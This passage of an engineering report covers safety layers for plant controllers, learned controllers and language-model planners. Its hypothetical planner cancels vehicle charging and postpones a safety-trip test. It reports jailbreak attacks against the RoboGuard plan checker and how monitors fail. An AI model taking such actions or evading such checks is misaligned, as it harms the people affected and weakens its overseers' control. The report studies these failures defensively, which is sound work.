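A gap between the two levels slows this down. If the optimiser gets control back at 3.5 MWh, the tank's level takes an hour to rise and an hour to fall, which still means 12 starts a day. Keeping to three starts a day would require a gap of 4 MWh, half the tank's capacity.

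Another remedy is a dwell time, a minimum period before the monitor can switch controllers again. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that switching between two stable controllers can itself make a system unstable, so the monitor should wait until the plant has settled under the backup before switching back. The dwell time also has to be longer than the delay in the control loop. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026), an experiment with AI agents that share control of a mobile network, estimated that delay at about 7 seconds, mostly because the agents acted only every 5 seconds. It therefore used a dwell time of 8 seconds, and the test software would not start a run with a dwell time below the estimated delay.

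Neither remedy stops the optimiser from draining the tank again once it regains control. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched designs, which return control once the danger has passed, from latched ones, which return it only when a separate release condition is met. For the chiller, that condition could require a tank level of at least 4 MWh, healthy sensors, an hour on the backup and a new plan that passes the monitor's check. After a second handover in one day, a person should find the cause before the optimiser runs again.

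### Enforcing rules at the controller's output

Many plants control their pumps and valves with programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers that repeat a short cycle of reading sensors, running a program and sending commands. An enforcer checks these commands against rules about their order and timing. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) contrasts enforcement with passive monitoring, which only detects and reports a breach.

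Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021), in *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, put a separate device between each PLC and the plant. The device could pass a command, suppress it or insert a missing one. They proved that their method leaves correct sequences unchanged and prevents incorrect ones. They tested it on a simulated three-tank water-treatment plant whose PLCs they infected with five kinds of malicious code.

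In the first test, the code stopped a PLC from closing the valve between two tanks. The enforcer kept the pumps off when the first tank was full, as its rules required. The second tank still overflowed because the rules did not cover that hazard, even though the enforcer's proof was valid. Lanotte and colleagues added a rule that every request to close the valve must lead to a closing command in the same cycle. The enforcer then sent the missing commands itself and prevented the overflow.

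Another rule prevented rapid switching by forbidding "open" and "close" commands to the valve within 10 seconds of each other. Rules that cover more cycles need more memory. Rules covering 1,000 cycles used 5% of the device's hardware and rules covering 10,000 used 13%, with negligible delay in both cases.

The enforcer relies on the plant's readings being correct, so it does not protect against a tampered sensor. Lanotte and colleagues also warn that noise or other disturbances could make a healthy controller look compromised and lead the enforcer to "correct" it wrongly. They tested the enforcer on a simulated plant without significant noise and left that problem for later work.

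### Operators who are not ready

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a tight turn over Arizona, and the aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Two warnings sounded in the cockpit and the instructor radioed three times before an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A system that only raised an alarm would have relied on an unconscious pilot to respond. Hobbs and colleagues use the case to introduce runtime assurance, with the human pilot as the main controller.

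Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. For example, the system stays off during landing and refuelling, and when equipment it relies on has failed. This ranking helped pilots accept the system. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch it off. To find out when stepping in would be too early, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers decided the system should act only with less than 1.5 seconds left.

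A plant operator usually has more time, but may be asleep at home. If the chiller stops with 4 MWh in the tank and a 1 MW load, the tank reaches its 2 MWh floor in two hours. An operator who takes 10 minutes to answer the phone, 40 to drive in and 15 to understand the problem can act in time. With 2.5 MWh in the tank, it reaches the floor in half an hour, so the automatic equipment must restore cooling or shed load before the operator can act. When the operator arrives, the display should show why the backup took over, what it is doing and how long the tank will last.

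Operators who never run the plant without its optimiser may have forgotten how. Running the plant on the backup for one day a month lets the owner test the handover and gives the operators practice. On the ordinary tariff, this adds £640 a month, because a day on the backup costs £2,240 instead of £1,600.

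## Limits and tests for controllers that learn

An engineer can trace a fixed optimiser's plan back to its objective, model and limits. A learned controller replaces some or all of these with numbers fitted to data, so the engineer has to test it to find out what it will do in a particular situation, such as when a tank is half full on a hot day.

The data usually cover a narrow range of conditions, because people ran the plant sensibly while they collected them. If a chiller has always supplied water at 6 °C, its records contain nothing about 9 °C. A neural network fitted to those records will still predict electricity use at 9 °C, but that prediction is only a guess.

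Optimisation makes such guesses more dangerous. A program that searches for the cheapest predicted command tends to pick one whose cost the model has underestimated. If 100,000 candidate commands have the same true cost, and the model's errors are independent with a standard deviation of £5, the lowest prediction will be about £22 too low. In practice similar commands have similar errors, which reduces the bias but does not reverse it. If running close to a limit saves money, the search also favours commands whose risk the model has underestimated.

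### Limits on averages and limits on each action

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a controller to earn as much reward as possible while keeping some measure of harm below a bound. In the usual form, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le\varepsilon$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $c_t$ measures how badly the plant breaks a limit at that step, and $\gamma$ sets the weight on later steps. The bound $\varepsilon$ applies to an expected total. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, call this a cumulative constraint. An instantaneous constraint, by contrast, has to hold at every step.

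The difference matters for the chiller's tank, which has a floor of 2 MWh to protect a server room. Suppose the owner allows an average shortfall of 0.1 MWh a day. A controller that keeps the tank at or above the floor for 19 days and empties it on the twentieth meets that bound exactly, but the server room overheats. A bound on probability also allows such failures, since a tank that stays at or above the floor on 99% of days can still fall below it on three or four days a year.

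A common training method, Lagrangian relaxation, multiplies the harm by a weight and adds it to the quantity the controller is trained to minimise. The training program raises the weight while the average harm is above the bound and lowers it when the average falls below. The weight works like the penalty on a slack variable, except that the program sets it. Su and colleagues class this method among those that encourage a controller to keep within a limit but cannot guarantee that it will. Averages are still the right measure for some things, such as comfort or a brief overload that a cable can tolerate.

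Engineers can limit each action by putting a shield, a type of safety filter, around the learner. Su and colleagues list shields among the methods that can guarantee hard limits, along with safety layers and projecting each action onto the permitted set. They add that a limit that holds in theory may fail on the real system, because simulators differ from plants and loads are uncertain.

### Training with a filter and taking it away

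A controller that learns by trial and error on a real plant needs a filter from the first day, because it will make mistakes as it learns. In Tearle and colleagues' racing experiment, the network learned behind a filter and needed almost no major corrections after a few rounds. This is good evidence about the network and filter together but weak evidence about the network alone, because the filter had kept the car out of the situations that would have tested it.

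A learner can misjudge whether a command is safe if the training record doesn't show that the filter changed it. On the chiller's hot day, for example, the filter changed the 13:00 command from "off" to 1 MW. The hour costs £120 and the tank stays at 6 MWh. If the program files this result under "off", the learner's estimates will wrongly rate "off" as safe. If somebody then removes the filter, the same command will switch the chiller off, and the tank will fall below its floor later that afternoon. Filing the result under "1 MW" gives a correct estimate for 1 MW but leaves the learner with no evidence about "off". Engineers should therefore log both commands. They can also penalise the learner slightly for each correction, which makes it less likely to rely on the filter.

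A filter added after training causes a different problem, because it can hold the plant in states that were rare in training. For example, a tank may stay near 3 MWh all afternoon when the controller would have emptied it by noon. The controller's commands in those states may be poor, although the filter still keeps them within the limits. Training the controller further with the filter in place should help.

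Removing a filter after training usually brings little benefit, because a filter that seldom acts barely reduces performance. It also removes protection in exactly the cases that training missed. If the hardware has no room for the filter, the engineer has to test the controller without it separately, in a simulator, starting from the states that the filter used to prevent.

### The cooling trials

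*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the best-documented trials of a learned controller on real equipment. DeepMind and Google ran the trial at two chiller plants with Trane, which supplies building management systems. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

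Every five minutes the controller took 50 sensor readings and chose 12 settings, including the chilled-water temperature and the numbers of pumps and cooling towers. Its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use and 24 other quantities for the next 15 minutes. The networks differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Each day the team retrained them on all the data recorded so far.

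The controller had to respect 59 constraints on its actions, such as keeping each chiller's set-point between 40 and 52 °F (4 to 11 °C). It could guarantee these because it considered only commands that satisfied them, up to 100,000 at each step. Another 24 constraints applied to later sensor readings, for example that the supplied water must stay at or below 45 °F. These depended on the networks' predictions. The program kept a command $a$ only if

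$$\mu(a)+\alpha\,\sigma(a)\le u$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the ten predictions, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, $u$ is the limit and $\alpha$ was set to 1. If the networks predicted a peak of 44.6 °F with a spread of 0.3 °F, for instance, the command would pass. At 44.8 °F with the same spread it would not.

The controller normally chose the remaining command with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding the spread as a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of steps, it favoured promising commands on which the networks' predictions differed, to collect more informative data, but these commands had to pass the same rule.

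The spread measures how far the networks disagree, not how wrong they are. All ten learned from the same records and use the same sensors, so a gap in the data or a faulty thermometer could cause errors in all of them at once. Even if the errors followed a normal distribution with that spread, a command that only just satisfied the rule would break the limit about 16% of the time.

Luo and colleagues judged it impossible to guarantee limits on future readings, and very hard to find out how large the penalties should be if those limits were treated as soft. The controller kept within these limits most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller it replaced. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them.

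Several protections worked independently of the networks. The building management system checked each command and could change it before it reached the equipment. The plant automatically returned to its rule-based controller if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or produced no command. Trane and the research team could also switch the learned controller off at any time. Only a person could switch it on again, so the handover was latched.

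In each trial the two controllers ran on alternate days for three months. The analysis excluded the two hours after each changeover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Engineers had tuned the rule-based controllers beforehand, so the comparison was stricter than one with an average building. But both trials took place between the hot and cold seasons, so the savings may not hold for a whole year. Savings were smaller in warm weather and at high load, when the equipment runs near capacity and the controller has fewer options.

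At some steps, no command satisfied all the constraints. The team traced this to conflicting limits and worked with Trane to relax them. It also found the rule-based controller taking actions that the learned controller would have chosen but was not allowed to take, and relaxed the limits that blocked them. The facility managers had never had to list their limits so precisely, so mistakes were likely. An engineer who relaxes limits should first find out what each one protects, since an optimiser will push a system to a necessary limit as readily as to an unnecessary one.

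A useful adjustment that the controller learned could become a hazard. The thermometers inside the chillers read 2 °F higher than the one on the shared supply pipe, where the 45 °F limit applied. The controller learned to set the chillers to 47 °F so that the pipe read exactly 45 °F, which was efficient and within the limit. If a technician then corrected the chillers' thermometers, the same set-point would send out water 2 °F too warm until the networks adapted or the fallback acted.

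### A distillation column in Japan

Few learned controllers have run industrial equipment for long. Su and colleagues say training and testing in real environments is relatively rare and occurs mainly in low-risk settings such as building energy management. Google's data centres were an early exception. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, reported savings of around 30% from the system that the cooling trials built on. This figure comes from the company and was measured against past performance, not by comparing alternate days.

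A longer test took place at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. In early 2022, a reinforcement-learning controller from the automation company Yokogawa took over for 35 days. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the controller after almost a year of field tests. The company claimed that steam use was 40% lower than under manual control and that no problems had been observed.

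Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support, reports more than four years of operation without problems caused by the model. An ENEOS manager made the claim at Yokogawa's own user conference. Neither company's account includes an alternate-day comparison like the one Luo and colleagues made. The 40% figure compares the controller with people turning valves by hand, so it does not show how a better conventional controller would have done.

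Other plants can learn more from how ENEOS introduced the controller than from the savings figure. Engineers trained the controller in a simulator built from plant data, and trained it further if they could not explain its behaviour. For the next six months, operators read its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. After that, the controller moved the valves itself within fixed limits. The plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active, and the manager said that the AI model "was never the only safety barrier".

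Operators were still uneasy at first. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, several called during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators could always return to normal control.

Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether the controller changed after a shutdown. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa said the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. In a later case study, it said a new version with higher stability started in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns. Either way, "four years of operation" covers more than one controller if the 35-day run is included, and a safety case needs the number of hours each version has run.

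### What to test before sign-off

A learned model can predict well and still be useless for control. In the cooling trials, the networks at first often predicted from the state of the plant alone, without using the commands. Their predictions were accurate on the old data because the old rule-based controller had kept many settings constant. But the new controller chose commands by comparing their predicted effects, and the networks predicted those differences poorly.

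Luo and colleagues found the fault by testing how the predictions responded to commands. They wrote down a few dozen relationships that cooling engineers knew and the data confirmed. For example, running two chillers takes more power than running one at a load of 200 tons (about 700 kW), but less at 800 tons. For each test, they started from a recorded state, changed one command and compared the predicted effect with the expected one. They used the average result as the main criterion for deploying a new model, and sometimes accepted a larger overall prediction error to get a better score on these tests.

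In the chiller illustration, a similar test would add 0.5 MW of chiller power for an hour and check that the predicted tank level rises by 0.5 MWh. Predictions that don't respond to the added power will tend to agree with one another, so a rule based on the spread between networks may miss the fault.

Fault injection means feeding the controller bad inputs on purpose. The cooling project had missing readings, stuck sensors, sudden jumps, impossible values and limits written in different units from the sensor readings, and each of these makes a good test. An engineer could freeze the tank reading at 4 MWh while the simulated tank drains. The controller may be unable to detect this, so the test should check that a second gauge or a monitor catches the fault before the level reaches 2 MWh.

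In shadow running, the learned controller receives live data and produces commands that nobody carries out. This is a safe way to find crashes and forbidden commands, but the old controller still determines which states the plant reaches. If the old controller always fills the tank by 06:00, the shadow test never includes a morning with a half-empty tank, even if the new controller would cause many of them. The six-month stage at ENEOS tested more, because the column responded to the learned controller's commands, though only those an operator had accepted.

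The owner can then give the controller more authority in steps. Google's system began in 2016 by giving advice that people carried out. When it took direct control, Gamble and Gao write, the company restricted it to a narrower operating range for safety, which reduced the savings, and planned to expand the range later. For the chiller, the steps might be set-points within 0.5 °C of the existing ones, then within 2 °C. Engineers should write down the conditions for each step before it begins, because a month of low electricity bills makes it tempting to excuse a few bad readings.

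Retraining complicates all of this, because a new model is a new controller. With daily retraining, as in the cooling trials, a version that passes its tests is replaced the next day. An owner can freeze the model and retrain it only at planned intervals, or test every new version automatically and keep the last good one ready to restore.

That test needs to be outside the learning system. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of self-improving robots, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that a checking program that judges changes to itself could learn to satisfy its own standard without getting better. They call for an evaluator that the learning system cannot read, train on or modify. When people add new tests, they also have to rerun them on older versions of the controller or keep a fixed subset of tests, to keep the scores comparable. In a plant, the test set could hold records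 of hot days and past faults that the retraining program never uses. A person should also review any new reward, recalibrated sensor or change to the equipment, because the old test set may no longer represent the plant.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a controller runs for $n$ hours without a dangerous failure. If such failures arrive at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing none is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

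$$\lambda_{95}=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Higher rates are hard to square with the clean record, but every rate below the bound remains plausible.

| Time without a failure | Upper bound per hour | Upper bound per year |
|---|---|---|
| 840 hours (35 days) | 3.6×10⁻³ | 31 |
| 2,160 hours (90 days) | 1.4×10⁻³ | 12 |
| 8,760 hours (1 year) | 3.4×10⁻⁴ | 3 |
| 35,040 hours (4 years) | 8.6×10⁻⁵ | 0.75 |
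| 3,000,000 hours (342 years) | 1.0×10⁻⁶ | 0.009 |

A three-month trial (2,160 hours) with no dangerous failures cannot rule out a rate of one a month, because the upper bound on the failure rate is still about 1.4×10⁻³ per hour. If the learned controller runs only on alternate days, it gets half the hours and the bound doubles to about 2.8×10⁻³ per hour. A single failure in the full 2,160 hours would raise the bound from 1.4×10⁻³ to 2.2×10⁻³ per hour.

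The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the controller does not change and that the test hours are typical of later ones. Tests on ninety mild days give little evidence about how the controller would perform in a heatwave. If a model were retrained daily and each version were judged only on its own record, 24 hours without a failure would support an upper bound of only one failure every eight hours. Running 342 plants for a year would supply the hours for the last row, but only if the plants, the model and the conditions were alike. A simulator can supply millions of hours in a week, but all of them are affected by the simulator's errors.

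At 0.2 demands a year, the chiller's trip had to reduce the risk by a factor of 100. If the learned controller produces no bad set-points in a 90-day trial, the engineer can rule out only a rate above 12 a year. At that rate, with the same cut-out and the same chance of somebody being in the room, the trip would need to reduce the risk by a factor of about 6,100. Lowering the bound to 0.2 a year would take 15 years without a bad set-point.

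The true rate may well be far lower, but the trial cannot show it. The engineer can add a simple, separate clamp that rejects any set-point below 6 °C. If the clamp works nine times out of ten and shares nothing with the cut-out, the trip needs a factor of about 610. The two-channel trip described earlier, which fails on about one demand in 1,000, is good enough.

The assurance therefore has to rest on the independent layers. A technician can trigger a clamp or trip on purpose, as often as the owner likes, instead of waiting years for the plant to need it. Makers of relays and thermometers also have failure records from many identical units, and neither device changes when somebody retrains a network. The layers need their own sensors, though, because a learned controller can come to depend on an error in a shared one, as with the 47 °F set-point.

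### Standards and European law in 2026

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, describes the risks and available methods involved in using AI inside a safety function, putting a conventional safety function around AI, and using AI to design safety functions. It is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements for plants to meet.

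ISO/IEC is preparing a fuller document, TS 22440, in three parts. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. Part 1 was registered as a project in May 2024, and Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

The EU's Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. According to a summary from the European Parliament, it makes third-party assessment compulsory for safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and for machinery with such systems built in to ensure safety functions. A learned safety filter might fall into this category, but a learned controller that only saves energy and has a separate trip against freezing does not appear to.

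The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The certification company Intertek (2025) points out that the term could cover only systems that keep learning in use, or also the far more common ones that learn before delivery and then stay fixed. So a manufacturer who freezes the model cannot be sure of avoiding the third-party assessment.

In July 2026, a second law, the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, stopped most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems from applying directly to machinery. According to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. A machine sold in early 2027 may therefore come under the new regulation before the detailed AI requirements exist.

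Manufacturers had asked for more time. A September 2025 industry paper, *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions*, warned that people might interpret some of the requirements differently. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects to the change because AI is increasingly replacing mechanical safeguards, and people can die if it fails.

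The omnibus also added a rule to the AI Act that AI used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, with no safety role, is not a safety component unless its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. The wording leaves unclear whether to judge that danger with the independent trip working or without it. The answer could determine whether the ammonia chiller's learned controller is a safety component, so the owner should record what each layer does if the controller sends the worst command it can.

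## Limits for planners built on language models

The worst command a learned chiller controller can send is a bad value for one of its settings, and an engineer can list those settings. A planner built on a language model takes a request in ordinary words and chooses its own steps, which may include writing messages, running programs and changing records as well as moving set-points. *Physical AI* describes robots in which a language model selects among skills the robot already has, and a conventional controller turns each selection into motor commands. The conventional controller's limits still apply, but some of the other methods are much less effective.

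### Which limits carry over

Speed, force and power limits carry over best to language-model planners, because they act on a measurement regardless of where the command came from. If a person comes too close to a moving robot, its safety-rated hardware stops it, whoever planned the motion. The chiller's 2 MW cap and 3 °C trip work the same way. A planner can still undermine a force limit if it can choose what the arm picks up, because the limit is set for a particular tool and load. The engineer therefore has to restrict what the gripper may hold, or set the speed for the most dangerous object within reach.

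A safety filter based on a barrier function or a reachability calculation needs a state that sensors can measure, a model of how commands change that state, and a definition of harm. All three are available for the chiller's tank, so its filter enforces the 2 MWh floor whichever planner is used. They are much harder to provide for a request such as "tidy the storeroom". A robot could do harm there by blocking a fire exit or throwing away somebody's records, and a model of joint angles and speeds includes neither.

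A watchdog still detects a planner that has stopped responding, but it does not check whether an answer is sensible. Its timeout also has to be set carefully, because a language model might take 2 seconds over one answer and 40 over the next. A timeout long enough for the slowest answer can leave the plant on an old plan for most of a minute, so the regulatory loops have to hold a safe set-point in the meantime.

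A monitor that judges whether a plan makes sense is usually another language model, and it may make the same mistakes as the planner. Suppose the planner produces a dangerous plan once in 100 requests and the monitor misses one dangerous plan in ten. If their errors are independent, a dangerous plan gets through once in 1,000 requests. If 30% of the planner's mistakes come from a misreading that the monitor shares, the figure rises to 3.7 in 1,000. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warn of such common-mode failures in robots where one learned model both predicts what an action will do and scores the result. A numerical check on a separate sensor has far fewer sources of error in common with the planner.

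The largest gap is that plant limits on power, temperature or speed do not cover actions a planner takes through other software. A planner with an email account can ask a technician to do something the planner cannot do itself, and one with a password for the maintenance system can reschedule an inspection. The engineer has to restrict such actions by limiting the planner's permissions. Each tool should have its own account with the fewest rights the task needs, and the network should allow connections only to listed addresses. The planner must not be able to change these settings, just as it must not be able to change the settings of a trip.

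### Checking a plan against rules

A plan checker examines the proposed steps before any of them runs. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes one called RoboGuard, which divides the checking between a language model and a formal procedure.

The designer first writes general rules, such as "do not harm people", and lists the commands the robot accepts. As the robot works, it builds a map of nearby regions and objects. A second language model, which never sees the user's request, reads the rules and the map and works out what each rule means in that place. If somebody is standing in region 3, for example, the rule about harm might become "never go to region 3". The model writes these results in linear temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, and RoboGuard joins them into one specification:

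$$\varphi_{\text{safe}}=\varphi^{(1)}\wedge\varphi^{(2)}\wedge\dots\wedge\varphi^{(n)}$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", so a plan must satisfy all $n$ rules. A conventional program then turns $\varphi_{\text{safe}}$ into a finite-state machine and runs the plan through it step by step. If the machine ends in an accepting state, the robot carries out the plan unchanged. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces the plan with behaviour that satisfies the rules.

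Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the result always obeys $\varphi_{\text{safe}}$, whatever the planner proposed. The proof does not show that $\varphi_{\text{safe}}$ captures what the designer meant. The enforcer for the water-treatment plant had the same weakness.

The researchers tested RoboGuard on a wheeled robot whose planner used OpenAI's GPT-4o. They wrote seven kinds of harmful request in ten wordings each and tried them in three kinds of simulated site, for 210 attempts per type of attack. Some requests were direct, and others used prompts built to get past the model's refusals.

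| Type of request | Harmful requests that succeeded without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Automated attack, prepared on the unguarded planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Automated attack on the guarded robot, seeing only its inputs and outputs | Not applicable | 2.5% |
| Automated attack with full view of RoboGuard's internal state | Not applicable | 5.2% |

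On the real robot, the automated attack succeeded with all 35 harmful requests when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on. With only 35 attempts, RoboGuard's true failure rate could still be about 8%. The robot also completed all ten safe tasks with RoboGuard running, but ten are too few to show that it rarely blocks useful work.

The failures came from the language model's half of the system. Some tests required it to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In a separate comparison in the office building, removing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised the attackers' success rate from 4.3% to 12.8%. With more randomness in its output as well, the rate rose to 25.7%. The formal half worked equally well throughout, enforcing whatever specification it received.

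RoboGuard also depends on the robot's map. In one real-robot test, somebody asked the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore and forbade the approach only after the robot detected someone. A person behind a door would not be on the map, so the robot still needs its separate speed and distance limits. Ravichandran and colleagues add that temporal logic may not suit cases where the physics of the motion is critical. For example, a plan to go to region 2 can satisfy every rule even if the robot takes the corner too fast.

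### One request, followed to the plant

Suppose it is 13:00 on an ordinary day at the chiller plant and the tank holds 3 MWh. An operator types, "The conference hall must be cold by 15:00, and it is in use all week." The planner can change set-points and has accounts on the vehicle-charging and maintenance systems. It proposes five steps:

| Step in the plan | Plant limit that can refuse it | Result |
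|---|---|---|
| Lower the chilled-water set-point to 4 °C | Set-point clamp, then the cut-out and the trip | The set-point stays at 6 °C |
| Run the chiller at 3 MW for two hours | Power cap | The chiller runs at 2 MW |
| Take any missing cooling from the tank | Safety filter | The tank stops at 2 MWh |
| Cancel the afternoon's vehicle charging to free the feeder | None | Drivers return to uncharged cars |
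| Postpone Thursday's trip test, which would stop the chiller | None | Nobody tests the trip |

The limits on the first three steps work however strange the request is. Cooling the hall takes 2 MW on top of the building's usual 1 MW, for a total of 6 MWh by 15:00. The capped chiller supplies 4 MWh. Supplying the other 2 MWh from the tank would leave only 1 MWh in it, so the filter stops the discharge halfway, after 1 MWh. The hall gets 3 MWh of the 4 MWh it needed and may be too warm at 15:00, but the server room keeps its reserve.

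The last step is the most serious. If the technician trusts the entry and waits until the next yearly date to test the trip, the interval doubles to two years. By the earlier formula, the trip's average probability of failure on demand rises from 0.0088 to 0.0175, and it drops from integrity level 2 to level 1. No filter or monitor on the plant will detect this, because the chiller has received no unusual command.

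A plan checker could refuse all five steps, but only if its rules cover the maintenance calendar or its language model identifies a calendar entry as part of a safety function. Permissions don't depend on that judgement, so if the planner's account has read-only access to the calendar, the fifth step always fails. The same restriction on the charging system stops the fourth. An engineer can write a table like this for a dozen likely requests and look for rows that no plant limit covers.

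### Filters that learn what harm looks like

Some kinds of harm are easy to recognise in a picture but hard to define with sensor readings. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses the example of a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets. Anyone can see a spill once the sweets are on the table, but a safety filter has to act before the arm has pulled the bag so hard that no later movement can prevent the spill.

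Their filter starts with a world model, a learned program that compresses each camera image into a list of numbers $z$, called the latent state, and predicts how an action will change it. A classifier trained on labelled images then gives each latent state a margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative if the image shows a failure. From these, another program learns a safety value:

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_{a}\mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}$$

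Here $a$ is an action and $z'$ is the next latent state. This is the reachability equation from the section on safety filters, with the latent state in place of measured positions and speeds. It uses the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ because some world models predict a range of next states. In the researchers' simulations the latent state contained 544 numbers, far too many for a grid, so the program learned an approximate value by trying actions inside the world model, without further real spills.

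The learned monitor had an F1 score of 0.984, where 1 would mean no missed failures and no false alarms. The filter reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered controller trained by imitation, so more than a third remained. When people controlled the real arm remotely, the filter corrected movements that would have caused a spill, and it still worked with bags and backgrounds of different colours.

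Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfectly solved value function would give assurance only with respect to the data used to train the world model and classifier. The filter also averages over predicted outcomes, so a few very bad ones can be hidden by many good ones. Nakamura and colleagues suggest using the worst of several predictions to make the filter more cautious.

A latent filter also cannot detect anything the world model leaves out. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe state and an unsafe one can have the same latent state, so the filter has to treat them alike. In the chiller room, a camera image of a pipe looks the same whether the water inside is at 6 °C or 3 °C. A filter using only those images would have to stop the chiller in both cases or in neither. Fixing this requires a thermometer, since more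 training cannot recover information missing from the images.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) deals with a different fault, in which the world model predicts the wrong future. Its filter compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next observation. It uses recent differences to set the size of a region of plausible states, then acts on the lowest safety value in that region. When the predictions get worse, the region grows and the filter intervenes earlier.

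Adaptive conformal inference, the method that sets the region's size, is designed to reach a chosen long-run miss rate. If the target is one miss in ten, each miss moves the confidence setting nine times as far as a correct prediction moves it back. This limits how often the region misses the true outcome on average, which is a weaker guarantee than a limit on each action. The region also grows only after a prediction has failed, so a robot gets no early warning when it first drives onto a slippery floor.

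*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of robot manipulation, describes latent filters as indispensable in practice for tasks that are hard to model, even though the filters lack strict guarantees. An engineer can use one to reduce spills and breakages, but should set the requirements for a trip or a force limit as if the filter were not there.

### Treating a conversation as a control problem

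In *Human-AI Safety*, Andrea Bajcsy and Jaime Fisac argue for applying control theory even to AI systems that only talk. They distinguish people's values, which belong in an optimiser's objective, from their needs, which are hard constraints. Safety means that the critical needs stay satisfied at all times. The usual way to make a language model safe is to train it towards answers that people approve of. Bajcsy and Fisac object that nobody can judge an answer in isolation, because the harm may depend on what the person does next.

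In one example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. "Take a bowl" is harmless advice until the child puts a metal bowl in the microwave. A filter that predicted the consequences would change the advice to "take a microwave-safe bowl". Similarly, if a planner at the chiller plant tells the operator that the low-level alarm is a known sensor fault, nothing goes wrong until the tank does run low and the operator ignores the alarm.

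Bajcsy and Fisac define a state with three parts: the physical world, the AI system's internal state, and the beliefs and intentions of the person interacting with it. Each message or action changes that state. A safety filter would look for a message after which the person's needs can still be met, whatever the person does within stated bounds. Designers of aircraft collision-avoidance systems use the same approach when they treat the other pilot as an opponent with limited thrust and angle of attack. The safety filter would also propose a safe alternative, whereas many AI monitors only detect a bad input.

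The state is hard to observe because it includes what an operator believes, which no sensor measures. Bounds on human reactions are also hard to set. If they allow for any reaction, the filter would block nearly everything, because somebody could misuse almost any sentence. If they come from data on typical behaviour, the guarantee fails for anyone who reacts differently. Bajcsy and Fisac hope that AI models trained on human behaviour will supply better bounds, but they call the right degree of pessimism an open challenge. Listing every constraint such as "no metal in microwaves" by hand is also impractical.

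The proposal is therefore a research programme, although a narrow version may suit a control room, where an operator has a short list of possible actions. An engineer can take each kind of message the planner may send and ask what would happen if the operator acted on a false one. If a false "known sensor fault" message could lead to a missed alarm, the display can require a second reading before anyone dismisses the alarm.

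### Evidence on resisting shutdown

The basic chiller controller has no incentive to avoid being switched off, because it never scores that outcome. An engineer cannot rule out such an incentive in a language model by reading its objective, because the objective comes partly from training and partly from the request, so researchers have to run the model and observe what it does.

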